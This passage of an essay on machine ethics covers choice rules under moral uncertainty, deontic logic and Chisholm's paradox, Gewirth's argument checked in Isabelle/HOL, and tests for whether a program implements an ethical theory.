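Drug Y has an 80% chance of being the best choice, but Sue should surely prescribe X. In a second version of the case, there is also a drug Z that would cure the patient if Y would kill him, and kill him if Y would cure him. Prescribing X is then certain to be objectively wrong, because either Y or Z would be better, yet it is still the only sensible choice. So a good choice rule sometimes selects an act that the agent knows is not the best one.

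Smith nevertheless refuses to define subjective rightness as maximising expected value, because many people who have no idea of the probabilities, or no time to do the sums, still need to know what to do. She suggests that each theory of objective rightness needs several rules, in a rough order of preference. Someone who can calculate expected values might do so, while someone with less information might use maximin or look for an option that is good enough. The rule a person ought to use therefore depends partly on what they can compute, so we cannot choose it without considering the last part of the decision system.

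She also points out that we can't identify a choice rule by its wording. "Maximise expected value" may be advice to people who are unsure which act would have the best results. But some philosophers use the same words as their criterion of rightness, and think there is no further question about whether the act was right in the circumstances. On their view, Pete's act was right. This view lets people know their duty more often, but it makes it hard to explain why Pete would have wanted better information if his act was already right in the only sense that mattered.

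### Uncertainty about the moral theory itself

So far the agent has known which values to use, but someone may be as unsure about ethics as Pete is about the lifts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that we should treat the two kinds of uncertainty alike. Each theory gives every option a choiceworthiness score, which measures how strongly the theory favours that option. For each option, we multiply each theory's score by our credence (degree of belief) in that theory and add the results.

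| Option | Theory 1 (credence 0.6) | Theory 2 (credence 0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| b | 8 | 5 | 6.8 |

A person who follows only the theory she finds more likely will choose *a*. Someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness will choose *b*, because it is only slightly worse than *a* according to Theory 1 and much better according to Theory 2.

One of the book's examples has the same structure as the case of drug X. Susan has one dose of a drug and two patients, a woman named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole dose would give Anne 50 units of welfare or Charlotte 100, and half the dose would give either of them 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human being's. Splitting the drug seems to be the cautious choice. It is certain to be slightly wrong,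 since it loses 1 unit on the first view and 2 on the second, but giving it all to Anne would lose 50 units on the second view, and giving it all to Charlotte would lose 50 on the first.

Following the most likely theory also makes the verdict depend on how we count theories. Suppose Sophie has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. Under this rule, she should kill the one. If she then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives 30% credence to each, the theory that forbids killing becomes the most likely, so she should not kill, even though she is just as confident as before that killing would be right.

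The philosopher Brian Weatherson doubts that we need rules of this kind. He thinks it is a kind of fetishism to care about doing whatever is right as such, as Dr Novak did when she gave her warning. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord answer that a conscientious person can care both about doing whatever is right and about things like helping the needy. Susan could hardly decide what to do about Charlotte by attending only to the features that matter, because she does not know whether Charlotte's welfare is one of them.

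### Comparing the units of different theories

In the table, we assume that a unit means the same in both theories. Suppose we divide all of Theory 2's scores by ten, so that it gives *a* −2 and *b* 0.5. Theory 2 still ranks the options and compares gambles in the same way, so it gives no reason to prefer either set of numbers. But *a* now has an expected choiceworthiness of 5.2 and *b* only 5.0, which reverses the recommendation.

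It may help to give every theory equal influence, for example by making the difference in value between the best and worst options the same for each theory. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object by comparing two utilitarian theories, one that counts only human welfare and one that counts an animal's life as half as valuable as a human life. A world with 100 humans and 800 other animals is worth 100 on the first theory and 500 on the second. If we rescale the second theory to run from 0 to 100, the 100 humans are worth only 20. But someone who starts to care about animals does not usually conclude that people matter a fifth as much as she used to think.

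The theories in this case agree about humans, which gives us a natural unit for comparing them. Other theories may have no such point of agreement, and a unit that seems natural may have strange effects. Brian Hedden considers a person who is unsure whether total or average utilitarianism is true. A policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If one unit of total happiness counts the same as one unit of average happiness, a person who maximises expected choiceworthiness must favour the policy unless she is more than 99.99999999% confident that the average is what matters, because the policy adds far more units to the total than it takes from the average.

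Makins proposes replacing the value a theory gives an option with how strongly the agent would desire that option if the theory were true. Her desires can then provide a common unit, and they need not grow in proportion to the largest values a theory assigns. This is reasonable if we are asking what it would be rational for her to do. But Makins intends these desires to reflect a compromise between morality and self-interest, so two people with the same moral beliefs may get different advice if one cares less about morality. This means *v* would depend on the agent's desires as well as on the moral theories.

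People can also be unsure whether to maximise expected choiceworthiness, follow the most likely theory or do something else. They would then need a rule for choosing between these rules, and might be unsure about that one too. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that no human is uncertain at every level, since most of us lose track of what the question means after three or four levels. They suggest, roughly, that a person should go up the levels until she reaches a rule she does not doubt, perhaps because she has never considered it, and then follow it.

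This stops the regress in practice, but a lack of doubt about a rule is a poor reason to think it is correct. The authors accept that any theory of this kind must at some point require people to follow a rule whether or not they believe in it. A decision system cannot avoid this, because something in it has to make the choice.

### Rewriting duties as values

A follower of Ross may object that *v* measures the results of an act, while the duty to keep a promise is not about results. One reply is to count a broken promise as one of the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines "consequentialising" a theory as building a ranking of outcomes that, combined with act consequentialism, gives the same or nearly the same verdicts as the theory. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* gives the example of an absolute ban on lying, which we can restate, roughly, by having each person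 assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. Some philosophers find consequentialising attractive because it preserves the simple procedure described in *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, a guest post on Daily Nous. We rank the worlds we could bring about and then bring about the highest.

*Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) proves that not every moral theory can take a consequentialist form. It defines consequentialism as the view that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, and that an act is right if and only if it leads to one of the best worlds available. Any such theory must meet three conditions, and each condition rules out some familiar theories.

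- Agent neutrality: people with the same worlds to choose from ought to make the same choice. Suppose that I violate someone's rights in one world and you do so in another. If each of us must avoid violating rights personally, I ought to choose the second world and you ought to choose the first.
- No moral dilemmas: there is always a right option. A theory that absolutely forbids violating any right breaks this condition if someone can't avoid violating one right or another.
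- Dominance: if one option is right and another is wrong when both are available, the second is never right when the first is available.

Brown illustrates the third condition with satisficing utilitarianism, on which an act is right if it produces at least 80% of the greatest well-being available. Suppose the options are worth 100, 80 and 120. The standard is then 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If we replace the 120 with 60, the standard falls to 80, and both 100 and 80 are right. No single ranking gives these verdicts, because the second case implies that 100 and 80 are equally good and the first implies that they aren't.

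The usual reply to the first condition is to give each person their own ranking. Brown objects that many rankings would then fit the same verdicts, because nobody has to choose between a world from my point of view and a world from yours. There would be no single thing, the good, that we all ought to maximise. This is a fair objection to calling the view consequentialism, but it matters little for a decision system, where any ranking that gives the right verdicts will do. The doctor can use a *v* that counts her own broken promises more heavily than other people's.

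Satisficing is more of a problem for the idea that ethics supplies only *v*. The satisficing utilitarian and the ordinary utilitarian agree about how good each world is but disagree about whether we must choose the best. If we keep their shared *v*, their moral disagreement is entirely about the choice rule. If we instead let the value of an option depend on what else is available, we could reproduce almost any theory by giving each permissible option a value of 1 and each forbidden one 0. The choice rule would then add nothing, and we would need to know which options were permissible before we could assign the values.

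Brown sets uncertainty aside, but uncertainty causes further trouble for absolute prohibitions. If killing an innocent person has infinite disvalue, then any act with even a tiny chance of doing so has an expected value of minus infinity. Driving to work, which carries a tiny chance of killing an innocent person, would then be as bad as an act with a 50% chance of doing so.

An absolutist could use a different rule, such as one Smith mentions without endorsing, which forbids any act with a probability above 0.001 of killing an innocent person. But suppose each of two acts has an independent 0.0006 chance of doing so. The rule permits each act, but if we count the pair as one act, the rule forbids it, because the combined chance is about 0.0012. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith have argued that absolutists cannot give a workable account of what to do under uncertainty. At the least, choosing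 a threshold is a further moral decision that the prohibition does not settle.

### Ethics that judge the reasoning

Even common moral rules are often partly about the agent's state of mind. Lying is roughly saying what one believes to be false in order to deceive someone. Attempted murder also requires certain beliefs, and Smith points out that the commandment not to covet a neighbour's house forbids something purely mental. One could argue that only the outward act is objectively wrong, and that the beliefs matter only to subjective rightness or blame. Smith has some sympathy with this argument but doubts that it works for every case, since it is hard to say what an attempt is without mentioning what the person was trying to do.

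Kant went further and tested the agent's reasoning. A maxim is the principle on which someone acts, including their purpose, and Kant asked whether one could will that everyone act on it. In his example, a man borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he cannot. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the man could not get money this way. An honest borrower might use the same words, and if the dishonest man unexpectedly came into money and repaid the loan, the results might be the same too, but his maxim would still have failed the test.

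We could try to include maxims in *v*, since Brown's outcomes are entire possible worlds and so include people's reasons. But a person who keeps her promise because doing so has the highest score is acting on the maxim "do whatever has the highest score". If the theory she wants to follow requires her to keep promises out of respect for other people, choosing by score may prevent her from acting for the reason that gave the act its high score.

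A consequentialist regards every decision procedure as a means to good results, so he can avoid a similar difficulty by choosing another procedure, as Railton's sophisticated consequentialist does. Kant did not regard respect for other people as a means to anything, so his theory would have to guide the agent's thinking directly instead of supplying numbers to a separate rule.

Virtue ethics raises the same issue in two forms. On a common formula, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord trace to Aristotle, an act is virtuous in some respect if a person with the relevant virtue would do it. Kant's shopkeeper, who always gives the correct change because honesty is good for business, passes this test. A decision system could also pass it by predicting what an honest person would do, without being honest itself. But we also judge people by why they act. An act is caring only if the person doing it cares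 about someone. A doctor might sit with a dying patient because she has calculated that she should, and do everything a kind doctor would do. If the patient found out, he might reasonably feel that something was missing.

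## Encoding an ethical theory in a formal system

A doctor can act on an ethical theory written in ordinary prose because she fills in what its author left unsaid. A computer can't fill in these gaps, so anyone who wants to encode the theory has to choose a logic, write down every premise, and decide how the program will apply the theory to a case.

### Duties that arise when someone breaks a duty

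Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Logicians write Op for "it ought to be the case that p". Standard deontic logic adds two axioms to ordinary logic, along with a rule that every theorem ought to be the case:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p implies q, and p ought to be the case, then so ought q.
- D: ¬(Op ∧ O¬p). It is never true both that p ought to be the case and that it ought not to be.

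Accepting axiom D of deontic logic, on which no act is both obligatory and forbidden, means taking a position in ethics. A doctor whose patient has threatened someone has a pro tanto duty to keep silent and another to speak, so the obligation operator O can't stand for Ross's pro tanto duties. Someone who believes in real moral dilemmas has to reject D altogether.

In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm found a difficulty that doesn't depend on dilemmas. His example consists of four sentences:

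1. A man ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

These sentences are plainly consistent, and none of them follows from the others. Let g stand for his going and t for his telling them. The first two sentences become Og and O(g → t), which give Ot by K. The third and fourth become ¬g → O¬t and ¬g, which give O¬t. But by D, Ot and O¬t can't both be true. We can avoid the contradiction by writing the second sentence as g → Ot, but then the second sentence follows from the fourth, because a conditional of this kind is true whenever its first part is false. If we instead write the third as O(¬g → ¬t), the third follows from the first.

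The third sentence states a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies because someone has broken another duty. Such obligations are common, and Ross's duty of reparation is one example.

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) tests a similar case on a computer. European data protection law requires companies to process personal data lawfully, and to erase data that they have processed unlawfully. Suppose a company has also agreed to keep a customer's data as long as it processes them lawfully, but has processed some of them unlawfully. Using standard deontic logic, a theorem prover derived a contradiction from this case. Since anything follows from a contradiction, it could also derive an obligation to kill someone.

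The problem disappears in a logic called system E, which the Swedish philosopher Lennart Åqvist developed. It ranks possible worlds from better to worse. "Given p, q ought to be the case" is true if q is true in all the best worlds where p is true. For Chisholm's example we could use this ranking:

| Rank | What the man does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Goes, and tells his neighbours he is coming |
| 2 | Goes without telling them |
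| 3 | Stays at home and tells them nothing |
| 4 | Stays at home after telling them he is coming |

In the best world he goes and tells them, so he ought to do both. The better of the two worlds where he stays at home is the one where he tells them nothing. So, given that he stays, he ought not to tell them, and there is no contradiction.

The drawback is that in system E we can't combine "given that he stays, he ought not to tell them" with "he stays" to conclude that he simply ought not to tell them. To advise him, we first have to decide whether to treat his staying as settled. If he could still leave, treating it as settled would excuse his staying too easily.

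### Separating the logic, the theory and the application

No single logic seems to suit every theory, so Benzmüller and colleagues designed a framework called LogiKEy with three layers:

- the logic, such as system E;
- the ethical or legal theory, written in the language of that logic;
- the application, such as a program that checks what a self-driving car or a smart home is about to do.

The application depends on the theory, and the theory depends on the logic. But nobody who saw the proof about Mary would conclude that someone should kill her. If a theory has unacceptable implications, its designers may revise the logic as well as the theory, much as Goodman recommended for rules of inference.

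To make the logics easy to swap, LogiKEy's designers translate them all into higher-order logic, which can express what their formulas mean. For instance, "given p, q ought to be the case" becomes the statement that, among the worlds where p is true, q is true in every one that is at least as good as all the others. The translation of system E takes about 30 lines of code, and a formula is valid in system E if and only if its translation is valid in higher-order logic. General-purpose theorem provers can then work on the translated formulas. However, no program can settle every question in higher-order logic, so a prover may run out of time without an answer.

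The framework doesn't remove the vagueness of moral and legal language. If a rule allows doctors to disclose secrets to prevent "serious harm", someone still has to decide what counts as serious. Benzmüller and colleagues suggest that experts use the software to try out definitions and see what each implies. This is useful, but the experts need some view about which implications are acceptable.

### Gewirth's argument in a proof assistant

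A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a proof and can sometimes find steps itself. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, used one called Isabelle/HOL to examine an argument by the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth hoped to show that anyone who acts at all must accept a moral principle, which he called the Principle of Generic Consistency. It holds that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. In outline, he argued as follows:

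1. I act for some purpose.
2. So I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must claim a right to them.
6. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so every agent has this right.

If Gewirth's argument succeeds, people who deny his principle contradict their own claim to be agents. In *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights*, Beyleveld (2011) writes that Gewirth's conclusion has met "widespread scepticism".

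Gewirth's argument is in the first person, so the encoding combines a deontic logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones with David Kaplan's logic of words like "I" and "here". "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, although the speaker could have been somewhere else. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) uses this truth from every speaker's standpoint to represent the necessity that Gewirth claimed for his conclusion.

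The commented source code, *Theory GewirthArgument*, distinguishes the premises that Gewirth gave from those that the proof also needed. He had said that agents regard their purposes as good, that whatever they need for a good purpose is also good, and that they need freedom and well-being for every purpose. The programmers added four further premises, roughly these:

- Being an agent is essential to whoever is one. It follows that if I am an agent from my own standpoint, I am one from everybody else's.
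- Given that something is necessarily good for a person, it ought to be the case, provided that it is possible.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible. This is stronger than the familiar "ought implies can", though it is close to what Gewirth wrote.
- Somebody interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state of affairs is not actually possible.

They also had to state that each person can have or lack freedom and well-being, because in this logic nothing impossible or inevitable can be obligatory.

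Isabelle verified that the conclusion follows from these premises, and an ordinary laptop can check the whole proof in under a second. The first version established that each agent must say "I have a right to my freedom and well-being". In April 2019 the programmers added a proof that each agent must say that every agent has this right. The step from "I" to everyone uses only logic, as Gewirth had claimed, because nothing in the proof depends on which agent it starts with. A second program, Nitpick, found a model in which all the premises are true, so they are consistent. The model contains one individual and two possible worlds, so we can learn little from it about whether the premises are true of a world with many people.

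The programmers had to assume that the premise about interference is true in every possible world. When they assumed only that it is true from each speaker's standpoint, the software could neither prove the conclusion nor find a counterexample.

The second added premise matters most to Gewirth's critics. Gewirth meant to start from non-moral considerations, so a critic can ask, as Hume did, where the "ought" comes from. In the encoding, it comes from this premise. The programmers regard this "ought" as instrumental, and they chose the weakest version of the premise they could find that made the proof work. But the formal "ought" does not specify whose duty it is or what kind. The proof therefore moves from "my freedom and well-being ought to be the case" to "it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with them". Suppose two shipwrecked sailors swim towards a plank that can hold only one.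 Each ought, for his own sake, to try to reach it, but it does not follow that either ought to let the other have it.

The premise that someone's well-being is possible if and only if nobody interferes with it is also doubtful. It implies that if an illness nobody caused makes well-being impossible for someone, somebody is interfering with her well-being. A weaker premise might avoid this, but the published proof uses the equivalence to replace "possible" with "not interfered with".

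These objections don't show an error in Isabelle's proof checking. Before the encoding, a critic could say that Gewirth's fifth step did not follow from his fourth. The step now follows with the help of added premises, and the critic can say which of them she rejects.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller mention András Kornai's proposal to use Gewirth's principle to ensure that a highly capable machine always respects human rights. The proposal assumes that the machine would recognise itself and us as agents. Even if it did, it could prove the theorem and not act on it, much as a person can accept a valid argument for keeping a promise and still break the promise. The theorem also does not settle the doctor's case, because both her patient and the person he has threatened have a right to freedom and well-being.

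### Axioms for making decisions and for judging them

A system can also fail to satisfy a principle even if someone used that principle to choose each of its decisions. In *Axiomatic Choice and the Decision-Evaluation Paradox*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) describe a decision as a situation, a rule, and the outcome the rule gives in that situation. Social choice theorists usually treat axioms as conditions on rules, but Abramowitz and Mattei treat them as conditions on individual decisions, which may concern any of these three parts.

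An axiom can apply to the outcome in a given situation or to the rule used to choose outcomes. For example, one axiom might require an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone worse off, while another requires a rule that always produces such outcomes. A person who follows either axiom in every situation will choose the same kind of outcome. But a single decision can satisfy the first axiom and violate the second, because a bad rule sometimes happens to produce a good outcome.

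The paradox needs only two situations and two outcomes, which allow four rules. In a medical version, a doctor hears a mild threat or a serious one, and either stays silent or gives a warning.

| Rule | Mild threat | Serious threat |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay silent | Silence | Silence |
| Warn only about serious threats | Silence | Warning |
| Warn only about mild threats | Warning | Silence |
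| Always warn | Warning | Warning |

Suppose her hospital adopts this axiom: "If the threat is mild, decide by the rule 'always stay silent'. If it is serious, decide by the rule 'always warn'." To comply, she stays silent about mild threats and warns about serious ones, so the rule she is following is "warn only about serious threats". When she stays silent about a mild threat, she isn't following "always stay silent", because she would have warned if the threat had been serious. Every decision she makes therefore violates the axiom, even though it has the outcome the axiom requires.

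This happens when each situation has a rule that satisfies the axiom there, but no single rule satisfies it in all situations. It can't happen with an axiom that is only about rules, or only about situations and outcomes.

If the hospital cares only about what doctors do, it worded its axiom badly and should just tell them to warn people about serious threats. But people sometimes care about the rule itself. In one of Abramowitz and Mattei's examples, a group chooses the option that beats every other in head-to-head votes, if there is one. Otherwise it uses the Borda rule, which gives each option points for its place in each voter's ranking. Suppose no option beats all the others, and the chair tells a member who insists on the Borda rule that the group used it. She gets the outcome she wanted, but the chair has misled her, because the group would have ignored the Borda scores if one option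 had beaten all the others.

### Theories that nobody can apply exactly

Even a correct encoding may take too long to compute with. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates this with a salad bar. Sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious, but they are horrible together, so we can't find the best salad by picking the best ingredients. We have to compare combinations, and n ingredients make 2ⁿ − 1 of them.

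A charity that wants to do the most good has the same problem if the value of each project depends on which others it funds. With 30 possible projects there are 1,073,741,823 combinations, and a person who considered one every second would need about 34 years. A computer that checked a billion a second would finish in about a second. But each additional project doubles the work, so the computer would need 13 days for 50 projects and more than 36 years for 60.

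Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size n, such as n² or n³. The salad problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class called NP. For many problems in this class, nobody has found a tractable general method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Some other problems are undecidable, which means no program could solve every instance, however long it ran.

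Stenseke finds such difficulties in all three of the main families of ethical theory:

- For consequentialists, they come from the number of possible plans, from working out what causes what, and from surroundings that change and that the agent can only partly observe.
- For deontologists, they come from very general rules, from situations where the right act depends on what others will do, and from logic and the meanings of words.
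- For virtue ethicists, who think people acquire virtue through experience, they come from how much an agent would have to learn.

He concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible" and that any actual machine has to trade the best answer against an answer in time.

These results mostly concern the worst cases of very general problems. The doctor has only a few options, so she faces nothing like the charity's calculation unless she tries to trace the effects of each far into the future. Some rules are also much easier to follow than others. To avoid lying, I need only attend to what I believe and what I am saying, whereas following the rule "never contribute to anyone's death" could require endless prediction.

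Given Bales's distinction between decision procedures and criteria of rightness, the results limit only the former, so an act utilitarian can keep her criterion. The results are more troubling for people who think a moral theory must be something we can live by. Stenseke suggests that complexity theory could help identify which problems we can reasonably expect a theory's followers to solve.

### When a system counts as implementing an ethics

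If no machine can apply an ethical theory exactly, the verdicts of every machine that tries to apply it will sometimes differ from the theory's. We then need a way to tell an imperfect version of one theory from a version of another.

Imagine a hospital testing two programs that advise its doctors on whether to disclose patients' threats. Forecaster, an attempt to encode act consequentialism, estimates how much harm disclosure would prevent and how much harm the loss of trust would do, and recommends disclosure if the first figure is larger. Matcher recommends disclosure if the patient has threatened violence against someone he names. The programs agree on all 200 past cases the hospital tries, because every dangerous patient in its records had named his victim. Then a patient says he will put a bomb on a commuter train. Forecaster recommends telling the police, but Matcher recommends silence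 because the patient has named nobody.

So agreement on tested cases is weak evidence that two systems have the same ethics, especially when the cases are alike. If the hospital had invented more varied cases, it would probably have found the difference. But for some purposes even agreement on every possible case isn't enough. Abramowitz and Mattei point out that a program trained only on situations and outcomes can never learn to distinguish two axioms that permit the same outcomes, even if its training covers every situation. If one of the axioms is also about the rule behind a decision, that difference doesn't appear in the training data.

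We might therefore ask whether the system reaches its verdicts for the reasons that the theory gives. This would exclude Matcher even if it always agreed with Forecaster. The test is hard to apply because an explanation given afterwards may be false. Abramowitz and Mattei illustrate this with a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. He proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings always meets three conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, it ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, and it has no dictator. Yet for any particular set of rankings, there are three rules that each meet a different pair of these conditions and all produce the same outcome. So a program could tell three people, each of whom cares about a different pair of conditions, that it had used the rule they wanted, and all three explanations would fit the outcome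 even if all three were false.

Another test is to change the theory and see whether the verdicts change with it. If the hospital decides to give patients' trust twice as much weight, someone can double one number in Forecaster and its advice will change in borderline cases, but Matcher contains no such number. Railton's Juan passes a similar test because of the condition on his devotion to his wife. The test can also be applied to Gewirth's encoding, where the published proof fails without the premise that supplies the "ought".

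This seems the most useful of the three tests, because it can reveal a difference that verdicts alone don't show and doesn't rely on the system's own account of its reasons. But the result depends on what we count as the system. Suppose someone runs Forecaster on every case that could arise and prints the results in a table. The table won't change when the theory does, just as Mill's nautical almanac doesn't change when astronomers correct their work. The table would therefore fail the test on its own, but it would pass if the system included a committee that kept recalculating it.

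A consequentialist might still prefer Matcher. If Forecaster's estimates were often badly wrong, doctors might save more lives by following Matcher, despite its mistake about the train. She would then have reason, on her own theory, to recommend Matcher even though it does not encode that theory.

For Kant, responding to changes in the theory would not be enough. In the design Benzmüller and colleagues have in mind for LogiKEy, one program proposes actions and another checks them against an encoded theory before the machine carries them out. If the theory only forbids certain acts and the checker works, the machine will comply with the theory however the first program arrived at its proposals. Kant's shopkeeper also complied with the rules of honesty, but Kant thought his honesty had no moral worth because it was self-interested.
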